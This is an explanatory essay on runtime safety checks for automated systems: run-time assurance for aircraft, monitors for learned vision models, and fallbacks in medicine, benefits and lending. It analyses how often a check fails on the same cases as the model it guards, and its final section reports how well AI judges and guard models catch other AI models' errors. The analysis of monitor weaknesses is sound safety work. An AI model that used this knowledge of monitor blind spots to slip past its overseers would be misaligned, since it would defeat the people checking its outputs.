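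Few systems have a recoverable set that a single formula can describe. Abdi and colleagues describe a method that approximates the system with linear equations and calculates an ellipsoidal region from which the safety controller can always recover. Engineers have used this method for automated F-16 landings. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues replace the advance proof of the safety controller with checks at run time. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that some designs store a sequence of safe commands in case such checks do not finish in time.

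This can be much harder outside vehicles, as with insulin dosing. A patient whose glucose is normal now but who has a lot of insulin still to act may be in the same position as the car near the wall, because a pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. More states are recoverable if a nurse can give glucose, but nobody can predict a patient's response as confidently as a car's stopping distance.

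### Requirements for aircraft

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) turns this pattern, which it calls run-time assurance, into requirements. It is mainly for unmanned aircraft with functions that don't meet aviation's usual development standards, including machine learning. An input manager validates the data, a safety monitor checks for misbehaviour, and a switch passes control to one or more recovery functions.

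The standard separates two boundaries that a simple output check usually merges. The outer boundary, called the predefined bounds, marks the limits of safe operation, and if the system crosses it, the safeguard has failed. The inner boundary, called the trigger threshold, marks where recovery begins. The gap between them must be wide enough to allow time for noticing the problem, choosing a recovery function, starting it, switching to it and completing the manoeuvre. Designers must quantify these delays. A wider gap also causes more false alarms, so ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable rate for them and to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

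ASTM also requires designers to work out where the safeguard applies. It covers only conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. Even an excellent monitor therefore provides no coverage without a recovery function for the cases it detects. Suppose a monitor works in daylight at up to 30 metres per second, and the recovery function works day and night at up to 20. The safeguard then covers daylight flight at up to 20 metres per second, and the designer must keep the aircraft within those conditions.

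Developers can't provide the required proof for the model, so they must provide it for the recovery components instead. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the standard and include a US Federal Aviation Administration official, explain that these components need the same level of assurance as the function they constrain. Developers can then update the model after certification with much less rework. Hobbs and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody has to verify the safeguard again when the model changes.

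That holds only if the safeguard doesn't depend on assumptions about the model. In the earlier example, an update that switches from units to millilitres breaks such an assumption, because the ceiling is still set in units. A worse model will also trigger the fallback more often. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed function, and Hobbs and colleagues likewise want some confidence in the controller.

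### Letting the safeguard use the model's outputs

A safety check kept strictly separate from the model can step in when it doesn't need to. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier design for self-driving cars. In that design, a learned system drives while a conventional program looks for obstacles using lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Geometry guarantees that the program detects any obstacle tall enough for its distance, and this sets a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the program stops the car. But the program can't recognise lanes, so it also brakes for some obstacles in the next lane.

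The new design gives the program the lane boundaries that the learned system has detected. The program brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues note that safety standards prohibit this kind of dependence on the learned system, because an error in that system could then disable the safeguard.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds under certain conditions. They draw the driving software as a graph, with an arrow wherever a fault in one function can cause a fault in another. The safety program may use a function's output if no path of arrows connects that function to the learned obstacle detector in either direction. Then, as long as lane detection is correct, a missed obstacle still can't cause a crash. The program may not use anything upstream of the obstacle detector, such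 as a learned step that prepares the sensor data, because a fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the program that checks it. It also may not use outputs from functions downstream of the detector, because that would create a loop that the analysis can't handle.

The guarantee applies only when obstacle detection is the sole failure. If lane detection also fails, the borrowing makes the risk higher than in the earlier design. Suppose a lane fault causes a crash half the time and misleads the new safety program half the time, and a missed obstacle causes a crash half the time if nothing intervenes. When both faults occur, the paper's formulas give a 75% chance of a crash for the learned system alone, 50% with the earlier safety program and 62.5% with the new one.

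So it matters how often the two faults occur together, and the graph can't show this. In the car Bansal and colleagues simulated, one learned system produces both lane boundaries and obstacle detections from the same cameras and lidar. The graph has no arrow between the two outputs, but glare could spoil both at once. The researchers assume that the sensors work and exclude double failures from the guarantee. Anyone who adopts the design would still have to show that such failures are rare.

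The tests used CARLA, a driving simulator, with ten runs for each system in each of two situations. All obstacles were stationary, and the researchers replayed the learned system's commands from an empty road so that it wouldn't react to them. With an obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system crashed every time on its own. Both safety programs prevented every crash, but the car stopped and never completed the route. With an obstacle in the next lane, no system crashed. The learned system completed all ten runs on its own, one with the earlier safety program and seven with the new one. Sixty short runs in a simulator can't establish a crash rate, but they do show how often an overcautious fallback can keep a car from completing its route.

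Bansal and colleagues also tried asking the model for a better plan before overriding it. The safety layer sends the planner the constraint that its plan violates, and the planner generates another. If the new plan passes the same check, the car follows it. Otherwise, the safety layer brakes. In a second simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with this method. Other output checks could also request a second output if there is time and the fallback remains available in case that output fails.

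### The cost of stopping good outputs

In those tests the researchers knew which outputs were wrong because they had caused the errors. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well monitors find errors that a model makes on its own. They trained a small image-recognition model to locate the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it hadn't seen in training. It was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

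They compared three monitors. One used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it was on a normal approach. Another measured properties such as brightness to find images unlike the training data. The last looked for unusual values inside the model itself. Scaled to 1,000 images, the results were:

| Monitor | Wrong answers stopped | Wrong answers missed | Right answers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
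| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Normal approach | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Unusual images | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Values inside the model | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together, the monitors had a miss rate of 52% and a false alarm rate of 39%. They nearly halved the number of wrong answers that got through, a risk reduction factor of 1.9, but they achieved much of this by stopping so many images. Stopping 408 of the 1,000 images at random would have caught about 82 wrong answers, only 15 fewer than the monitors caught. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed. The monitor inside the model was the most selective, catching 40 wrong answers, compared with 21 for random stopping at the same rate.

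This comparison is a little unfair to the approach monitor, which is meant to reject images from outside the planned conditions even when the model is right. The monitors also responded differently to damaged images. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 81.6% of images. The monitor for unusual images rejected every image, while the monitor inside the model caught about one wrong answer in 17. Under moderate frosted blur, the monitor for unusual images caught fewer than one wrong answer in six.

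Dario and colleagues used simple monitors to illustrate each type, so better ones are surely possible. They conclude that the current monitors stop the system too often for safety-critical use. An aircraft that loses two out of five images needs another way to find the runway, or enough fuel to abandon the landing and try again.

### Stopping, continuing or slowing down

Engineers describe a system by what it does after a failure, and *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) distinguishes three responses. A fail-safe system moves to a condition of minimal risk, as when a car makes a controlled stop. A fail-operational system keeps working by switching to another component, preferably a simple one without AI. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, as when a car slows down, leaves a larger gap and asks the driver to take over.

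A fail-safe design suits a system that can stop without danger, but Yang and Wang point out that needless sudden braking on a clear highway can be hazardous. They tested a monitor for a simulated pedestrian detector, using a rule that the detector must stay confident about any nearby pedestrian in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 difficult runs, the detector broke its safety requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It missed the other two because the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule didn't cover. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that this result is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 3.6%, or about one run in 28. If each false alarm made the car brake hard, that rate would endanger the drivers behind it.

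More ambitious designs are fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to run several different AI systems for recognising objects and exclude any that disagrees with the majority. If the scene looks unfamiliar, the car switches to a program without AI that recognises objects by their shape in lidar data, and if that isn't enough, the car stops.

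Researchers tested parts of this approach on a Volkswagen in a car park. A camera system classified a poster of a car as a truck, while a lidar system detected no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. Two disagreeing systems can't form a majority, so stopping was the only sensible response. The car also stopped for a person lying on the ground, a posture missing from the training data. The tests support the emergency stop but not the claim that the car can keep driving safely, because the researchers haven't yet validated the automatic switch to the program without AI.

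### When the check itself fails

A check can crash, run out of time or lose its data. The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. Abdi and colleagues point out that if a fault in the operating system crashes the safety controller or the decision module, nothing protects the plant.

In this design, the safety controller runs first in each control period and places a safe command in the queue for the machinery. The complex controller then calculates its own command, and the decision module replaces the safe command only if the new one passes its check. If the complex controller or the decision module crashes or takes too long, the safe command is already in place. If the safety controller itself misses its deadline, a separate hardware timer restarts the whole computer, which reloads its software from memory that no program can alter.

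The remedy assumes that faults make the safety controller and the decision module stop responding instead of giving wrong answers, and that the sensors keep giving correct readings. The restart must also finish before the machinery needs its next command.

Many output checks outside engineering let the model's answer go ahead unless the check blocks it, so an overloaded check lets everything through. A hospital can avoid this by releasing a dose only after it receives an explicit pass for that patient, dose and hour. It must also decide what the patient gets while waiting for a pass, a question that Abdi and colleagues' design settles in advance with the safe command.

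Missing data can cause a failure that is harder to notice. If a rule compares the dose with the patient's weight and the weight is blank, badly written software may find no violation and pass the dose. Besides pass and fail, the check needs a third result for when it can't make the comparison. ASTM's standard supports this approach for aircraft. The input manager reports the quality of its data, the recovery function accepts only validated data, and designers must ensure that the system detects and handles failures in the safeguard's own components. A recovery function that depends on the same data as the model would be no use when that data is lost.

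### Decisions with no harmless default

A car can usually stop somewhere safe, but many decisions about people have no safe fallback, because every available outcome can hurt someone, and so can waiting. Even a trading firm's kill switch, which cancels its orders, leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought.

Suppose a model ranks patients by urgency as they arrive at an emergency department, and a check halts any ranking based on incomplete data. A patient arrives with internal bleeding, but the blood pressure reading never reaches the computer. The check halts the ranking, and the software leaves the patient at the bottom of the list. The software logs this as a successful intervention, even though it delayed urgent treatment and the model's ranking may have been right.

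The idea of a recoverable set applies here too, with waiting time in place of stopping distance. If a nurse's assessment is the fallback, the halt is safe only for patients who can wait until the nurse reaches them. If a patient can safely wait only ten minutes, a nurse who takes fifteen arrives too late. The time limit for a fallback should therefore depend on how long the person can safely wait, not on the department's usual pace. If staff can't meet that limit, the halt should trigger something faster, such as an immediate call to a doctor.

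The patient also needs a temporary priority until the nurse arrives. The department could treat anyone whose ranking was halted as urgent. If this moves three of thirty waiting patients up the list, the others wait a little longer. But if a network fault halts all thirty rankings, everyone becomes urgent and the list no longer helps staff choose whom to see first. The department then needs a procedure for ranking patients without the model, and enough nurses who can still carry it out.

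A benefits agency faces similar choices over a longer period. Suppose it makes 10,000 payments of $200 a week, and 100 of them are wrong because the recipient isn't entitled to the money. A check stops 80 of the wrong payments and 320 correct ones. Its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is only about 3%, but four in five of the people whose payments it stops are entitled to the money. Some of them may miss a rent payment or go without food.

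The agency could instead flag these payments and let them go out while staff review them. It would then pay $16,000 a week to people who aren't entitled to it, but it wouldn't withhold $64,000 from people who are. This favours paying during the review, because the agency can absorb its loss or recover some of the money later, whereas a late payment doesn't reverse an eviction. Demands for repayment can push people into debt, so the agency should decide beforehand which overpayments it will write off. It might also hold back part of any unusually large payment until staff have reviewed it.

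Refusing a loan can harm the applicant, who may lose a house or have to borrow elsewhere at a higher price, even though the refusal can look like a safe state to the lender because no money leaves the bank. Approving the loan can also cause harm, because the applicant may be unable to repay it. If the lender's check turns every doubtful approval into a refusal, the lender's records will show few bad loans, but they won't show how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, because those people never received the money. The check will look better than it is, and the lender may never discover the mistake.

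A partial loan is often useless to someone buying a house. Until it can decide, the lender would do better to keep the application open, hold the quoted interest rate and tell the applicant when to expect a decision. That date should be early enough for the purchase to go ahead. By then, a loan officer or a simpler scoring system has to decide, in line with any legal duties that apply to automated decisions. If the lender has no one to do this, holding the application only delays the refusal.

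All of these fallbacks need enough people to review the cases, however good their judgment is. If the benefits agency's staff can review 300 cases a week and the check sends them 400, the backlog grows by 100 a week. After ten weeks it reaches 1,000, and each new case waits more than three weeks. The agency could hire more reviewers or use a simpler set of rules for some cases. It could also loosen the check so that it stops only 300 payments a week, but then more wrong payments would get through, and the agency would have to claim a smaller risk reduction for the check.

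## How much risk does a check remove if it fails on the same cases as the model?

Suppose an insulin model recommends a wrong dose in one case in 100, and its output check misses one wrong dose in 20. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one undetected wrong dose in 2,000 cases. This estimate is correct only if the check catches the model's errors at the same rate as errors in general. Often it doesn't, because cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for the check.

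### The escape formula

Let *x* be one case, such as a particular patient at a particular hour, drawn at random from the cases the system meets in use. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the model errs on that case, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the check misses the error if there is one. A wrong output for this case then gets past the check with probability *b*(*x*) × *t*(*x*). The average of this product over all cases is the escape probability, the share of all outputs that are wrong and get through. If E stands for an average over cases, then:

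escape = E[*b* × *t*] = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

E[*b*] is the model's average error rate, here 1%. E[*t*] is the check's average miss rate over all cases, including those the model gets right, and is 5%. A tester could measure E[*t*] by putting a wrong dose into each of a random sample of cases. If the failures are independent, the escape probability is the product of the two averages, 0.05%.

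The covariance, Cov(*b*, *t*), corrects for any overlap. It is calculated by multiplying the amount by which *b* exceeds its average in each case by the amount by which *t* exceeds its average, then averaging the results. The covariance is positive if the check tends to be weakest where the model is weakest, so that more errors escape than the simple product suggests, and negative if the check is strongest there, so that fewer escape. It is zero if either the model or the check performs equally well on every case.

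In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies this formula to AI systems that write software and others that look for flaws in it. He measures the overlap with a coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed escape rate divided by the product of the two averages. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent. The ratio also equals the check's miss rate on the model's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors from elsewhere. If independent failures would give a risk reduction factor of 20, a ratio of 4 reduces it to 5.

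Ghanem expects ratios above 1 when the model and the check learned from similar material. More generally, if the same underlying difficulty makes both more likely to fail, the covariance between their failures can't be negative.

### A worked example

Suppose 5% of the insulin patients are taking steroids, which raise blood glucose. The model saw few such patients in training, and the check relies on a dosing guideline that barely mentions them. In these hard cases, the model errs 15% of the time and the check misses 60% of errors. To keep the overall averages at 1% and 5%, the model must err in about 0.26% of the other cases and the check must miss about 2.1% of errors there. For 10,000 doses, the results are:

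| | Hard cases | Other cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Wrong doses | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Wrong doses that get through | 45 | 0.5 | 45.5 |

The check lets through about 46 wrong doses, almost half of the model's errors, for an escape rate of 0.46% and a risk reduction factor of 2.2. If the failures were independent, 5 would get through and the factor would be 20, which exceeds the factor of 10 that IEC 61511 allows for ordinary control software. The coincident-failure ratio is about 9.

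The average miss rate is therefore a poor guide to which check to buy or how to improve one. If the developer makes the check perfect in the other 95% of cases, its average miss rate falls from 5% to 3%, but the risk reduction factor stays at 2.2 because nearly all the errors it missed were in the hard cases. If the developer instead halves the miss rate in the hard cases, the average falls only to 3.5%, but the factor rises to 4.3.

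Adding more checks also helps less than the simple multiplication suggests. Suppose the hospital adds more checks with the same weakness for steroid patients. The checks aren't copies of each other, so each has its own chance of catching the error in any one case.

| Number of checks | Factor if independent | Factor in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 400 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 6.2 |

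Three checks together do less than a third of what one independent check would do. Identical copies would do worse still.

### Evidence from separately written programs

This way of calculating began with research on N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the system takes the majority answer. Its advocates assumed that programs from teams that didn't communicate would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that the programs may not fail independently even if the teams work independently.

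They treated each program as a random draw from all the programs a population of programmers might write. The difficulty of an input is the share of those programs that fail on it. The chance that two programs both fail on a random input is then the average of the squared difficulty, which equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance replaces the covariance because both programs come from the same population. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

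Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of 25%. The excess comes only from the shared conditions, because neither coin affects the other. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the same effect with two emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably harsh for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail than its overall record suggests.

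The excess is tiny for the coins but can be very large for reliable programs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. A majority vote among five programs would reduce failures by a factor of more than 100,000 if the programs failed independently, but in their model it reduces them by a factor of about 100. To get below one failure in a billion, the designer would need 17 programs instead of five.

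Knight and Leveson soon tested the assumption with real programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 test cases. In 1984, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

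The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson's statistics imply that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on only about 126 tests.

The overlap varied greatly from pair to pair. Programs 6 and 22, from different universities, failed together on 15 tests, close to the 11 that independence predicts. Programs 8 and 20 also came from different universities, but program 20 failed on all 323 tests that program 8 failed, despite failing on fewer than one test in 1,000 overall. Comparing these two programs' outputs might therefore have caught few or none of program 8's errors. It could have caught some, because the researchers counted a test as a failure if any of its 241 results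 was wrong, and the two programs may have been wrong in different ways.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and Knight and Leveson didn't think an unclear specification caused them. For example, programmers had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these angles. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Keeping the programmers apart more strictly wouldn't have prevented this, because they made the same mistake separately.

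The experiment covered one fairly short program, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other applications. But the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as the others. Ghanem summarises more recent experiments with AI coding agents, which also found far more joint failures than would be expected if the agents failed independently.

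Overlapping failures reduce the benefit of a second program but don't necessarily eliminate it. Knight and Leveson grouped their programs in threes and took the majority answer. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that these groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were less reliable than some single programs, so an average benefit doesn't guarantee a benefit in any particular system.

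An output check differs from these programs because it judges an answer without necessarily producing its own. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, call this arrangement asymmetric because one part does the work and the other detects its errors. They note that this design is more popular and less controversial than N-version programming. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that its value also depends on how often the check fails at the same time as the part it checks.

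Littlewood and colleagues also describe a 1985 experiment with a design much closer to an output check. Professional programmers built a system that tested the main program's results and switched to a second program when the test failed. This masked about 70% of the main program's failures, a risk reduction factor of about 3.3. One experiment can't establish a typical value, but this one shows that a low factor can occur in an experiment as well as in a calculation with invented numbers.

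For hardware, engineers often use a beta factor, the probability that when one component fails, others have failed from the same cause. Littlewood cites values between 0.07 and 0.4. In the insulin example, the check fails on about 0.46 of the model's errors, a little above this range. The comparison is loose because hardware components also fail from wear. Littlewood adds that the beta factor may change as components improve, since engineers may remove the separate causes of failure and leave the shared ones.

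### Checks of a different kind

Eckhardt and Lee's result is pessimistic partly because it assumes that the same inputs are hard for every program. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) allowed the programs to be developed by different methods, so that different inputs could be hard for each. This makes the extra term a covariance again, which can be negative, so in theory two programs can fail together less often than independent ones would.

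A different check could do the same for the insulin model. Suppose its average miss rate is still 5%, but it misses only 2% of errors in the hard cases and about 5.2% in the others. Fewer than three of the model's 100 wrong doses then get through. The risk reduction factor is 36, compared with 20 under independence, and the coincident-failure ratio is 0.56.

A dose ceiling might have this advantage if the model's errors with unfamiliar patients were mostly large overdoses, but a developer would have to show that they were. When Desman and colleagues' insulin model differed most from clinicians, it proposed much less insulin than they had given, and a ceiling would not catch a dose that was too low.

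Littlewood and colleagues report that one experiment found a negative correlation between two development methods. They consider the case rather contrived because the researchers had planted the errors, and they see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. Detecting the correlation took 13 programs from one method and 29 from the other, far more than any ordinary project would have.

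A check that is very unlike the model may also be much worse at catching errors. An entirely independent check that missed half of all errors would have a risk reduction factor of 2, slightly less than the 2.2 of the overlapping check in the worked example. A buyer therefore needs to compare how often each check misses the model's own errors, because that rate reflects both the check's quality and its overlap with the model.

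Ghanem makes the strongest claim for deterministic checks and mathematical proofs. They don't learn from examples, so he sees no reason to expect them to share a model's error patterns. He considers coverage their main weakness. The ten-unit ceiling's performance on large overdoses doesn't predict its performance on small ones, so he recommends a separate coincident-failure ratio for each class of error. He adds that no such check can correct a mistake in the requirement it enforces.

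Two copies of the same software sometimes avoid failing together if they run under slightly different conditions. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers that ran two copies slightly out of step. These systems survived 82% of software failures, because many of the failures depended on the momentary state of one machine. Running two copies wouldn't help against a wrong dosing rule, because both would apply it.

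### What the flags can't show

The hospital can learn little about the errors its check has missed by looking at the doses it has flagged. Suppose the check's false alarm rate is 2%. Of 10,000 doses, 9,900 are acceptable, so the check flags about 198 of them by mistake. If its failures are independent of the model's, it also flags 95 wrong doses, and about one flag in three is justified. In the correlated example, it flags only about 55 wrong doses, and just over one flag in five is justified.

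Staff could confirm which of those 253 flags were justified and still not discover the overlap. An independent check on a better model, with an error rate of 0.57%, would produce almost the same record, with about 54 justified flags and 199 false ones. But that system would let through only about three wrong doses, compared with about 46 in the correlated one. Staff would have to examine doses that the check passed to tell the two systems apart.

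Such a review can take a lot of expert time. As in the earlier calculation for dose ceilings, a check must stop about 300 representative unsafe outputs without a miss to show with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. If the model errs 1% of the time, finding 300 errors takes about 30,000 decisions with known answers. At five minutes per case, an expert would need 2,500 hours to determine the correct answers. If the check misses one error, the test must include 473 errors, or about 47,300 decisions.

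The test is harder to run on a more accurate model because errors are rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, collecting 300 errors takes about 300,000 decisions. Stronger claims also require more data. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 demands without a failure. If each model error counts as one demand on the check, a model that errs 1% of the time would need to make about 460,000 decisions.

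Testing the model and the check separately doesn't show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extremely high reliability that life-critical software needs, because joint failures would be too rare to observe in any practical test.

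### Why planted errors can mislead

Planting errors is much easier than waiting for the model to make them. A tester takes 300 cases with known answers, changes each answer to a wrong one, and counts how many the check catches. In the worked example, if the tester chooses the cases at random, the check misses about 15 of the 300, which suggests a risk reduction factor of 20. But the check would miss about 137 of 300 errors that the model made itself.

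The test goes wrong because only 5% of the planted errors involve steroid patients, compared with 75% of the model's own errors. Planted errors may also be too easy to spot. A tester might create one by multiplying a dose by ten, while the model's mistakes may look like reasonable doses for a slightly different patient. So even for the same patient, a check can catch the planted error and miss the model's.

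Planted errors are still useful for comparison. Ghanem proposes testing the check on the model's own errors and on errors from an independent source. Dividing one miss rate by the other gives the coincident-failure ratio. A small test can reveal a large overlap. If a hospital reviews 2,000 doses and finds 20 of the model's errors, a check with a 5% miss rate should miss about one of them. The check in the worked example would miss about nine. Five or more misses would be strong evidence against independence, since a check with a 5% miss rate would miss that many less than 1% of the time. But a good result on 20 errors would not prove that the miss rate is low.

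A developer can also plant errors where the model makes mistakes. To do this, the developer divides the cases into groups, measures the model's error rate and the check's miss rate in each, and weights the results by how common each group is. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method of this type for learned components in vehicles. They divide driving conditions into situations, such as windy nights with rain, and estimate the component's failure rate in each. In their tests with a program that detects people and vehicles, the separate rates exposed weaknesses that a single overall rate had hidden.

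Dividing cases into more groups makes it easier to find where the model and the check fail together, but it leaves less evidence in each group. Three conditions with two values each give eight groups, so getting 300 errors in each would require 2,400 in all. A developer also can't separate cases by a difference that nobody has recorded. If the hospital's computer doesn't show who takes steroids, the hard cases will be scattered among the others, and the group averages can hide the overlap in failures just as the overall average can.

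Any test result also applies only to the version of the model that the developer tested. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated a car with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor. Training the controller further sometimes made it safer but made the monitor less effective, and could make the car as a whole less safe.

In the insulin example, suppose retraining eliminates the model's errors in ordinary cases but raises its error rate with steroid patients from 15% to 16%. The model's overall error rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, but the number of wrong doses that get past the unchanged check rises from about 46 to 48 in 10,000. Ghanem therefore recommends measuring the ratio again whenever the model or the check changes. If the developer claims a miss rate below 1% and the model still errs in 0.8% of cases, each new test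 will take about 37,500 decisions.

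## Can one AI model serve as an independent check on another?

A fixed rule can cap an insulin dose, but it can't judge whether a chatbot's advice helps a customer hide money from the authorities. Another AI model often can, though it may have been trained on much the same text as the model it checks, so both may get the same cases wrong. The insulin example used made-up figures for this overlap in errors, but researchers have begun to measure it in language models.

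### How a learned check works

A learned check reads the output together with the policy it has to apply, and often the user's request or the data behind the output. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that looks for breaches of Chinese financial rules. It receives a chatbot's response, the customer's question and a list of 35 kinds of violation, and returns "safe" or "unsafe" along with any violations that apply. The question provides context, but in 2.9% of the test cases a harmless question drew a response that broke the rules.

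Other learned checks return a score, such as a 30% probability that the output is unsafe, and ordinary software halts or flags any output whose score exceeds a threshold. Settings like this threshold can matter as much as the choice of model. Dou and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard, a general-purpose guard model, on 1,020 exchanges that experts had labelled. The model has a strict and a loose setting, which treat controversial content differently. Its F1 score for detecting unsafe responses was 73 on the strict setting and 19 on the loose one.

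F1 combines the share of unsafe responses that a check catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect check scores 100. About 31% of the responses were unsafe, so a check that flagged every response would have scored 47. Llama Guard 3, another general-purpose guard, scored 29. The much larger GPT-5.1 scored 64, and FinGuard scored 85. General-purpose guards screen for broad harms such as toxicity, but most financial violations depend on specific rules.

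FinGuard had an advantage because its training data and the test came from the same process. So Dou and colleagues also had experts write 100 prohibited customer questions based on policy documents that were new to the model. FinGuard's F1 score of 68 means it missed 48 of the 100. After further training on those documents, it missed 12. Every question was prohibited, so this test couldn't measure false alarms.

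A false alarm rate on its own is just as hard to interpret, because a check that never flags anything also raises no false alarms. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports that, in tests based on the rules for Californian lawyers, Azure Content Safety raised no false alarms, while Bedrock Guardrail raised them on 11% of acceptable cases.

### Miss rates on clinical outputs

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured both rates for six models. They judged the work of AI agents that look up results and place orders in simulated patient records. Starting from 193 correct runs, Ghafouri made 416 copies with one planted error each, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold dose or a missing laboratory test. With access to the full record, the judges performed as follows:

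| Judge | Faulty runs missed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11% | 5% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 29% | 1% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 4% | 14% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15% | 3% |
| MedGemma 27B | 22% | 3% |

MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 tuned for medicine, was the only judge to miss any tenfold overdoses, and it missed four of nine. All six judges are weaker than the strongest current models, so a better judge might miss fewer errors. But Ghafouri planted the errors, and judges may miss more of the errors that agents make themselves. If errors were rare, occurring in 1% of runs, three quarters of the strongest judge's flags would be false alarms.

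The judges did worst when an agent misreported a value from the record, catching about half of these errors on average even though they were given the correct value. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and nine mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record. Asking a judge to explain its verdict therefore doesn't guarantee that the verdict will follow from the explanation.

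Results in other clinical tests depended heavily on the cases. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a judge flagged all six answers that most clinicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the answers they considered acceptable. With only six unsafe answers, its true miss rate could be as high as 39%. *TAF-MED* (2026) compared GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with two physicians on 1,200 responses to people who said they would treat themselves. GPT-4o's F1 score was 95 for clearly unsafe responses but only 58 for the 48 borderline ones. Most disagreements between the physicians also involved borderline responses, so part of the difficulty was deciding what the policy meant.

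### When several models answer the same questions

None of these tests shows whether a check fails on the same cases as the model it guards. Researchers can look for shared errors by giving several models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. This measures whether the models tend to get the same questions wrong, but it doesn't measure how well one model checks another's work, because no model is given another's answer.

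Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time. In most of these cases, comparing the two answers would not have revealed the error. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often a second model errs when the first one does.

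The more accurate the models were, the more similar their errors were, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. One possible reason is that the questions they still got wrong were misleading or had faulty answer keys, which would lead every good model to make similar errors.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent judges a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, the effective number of judges is:

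*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to no more than 2.6.

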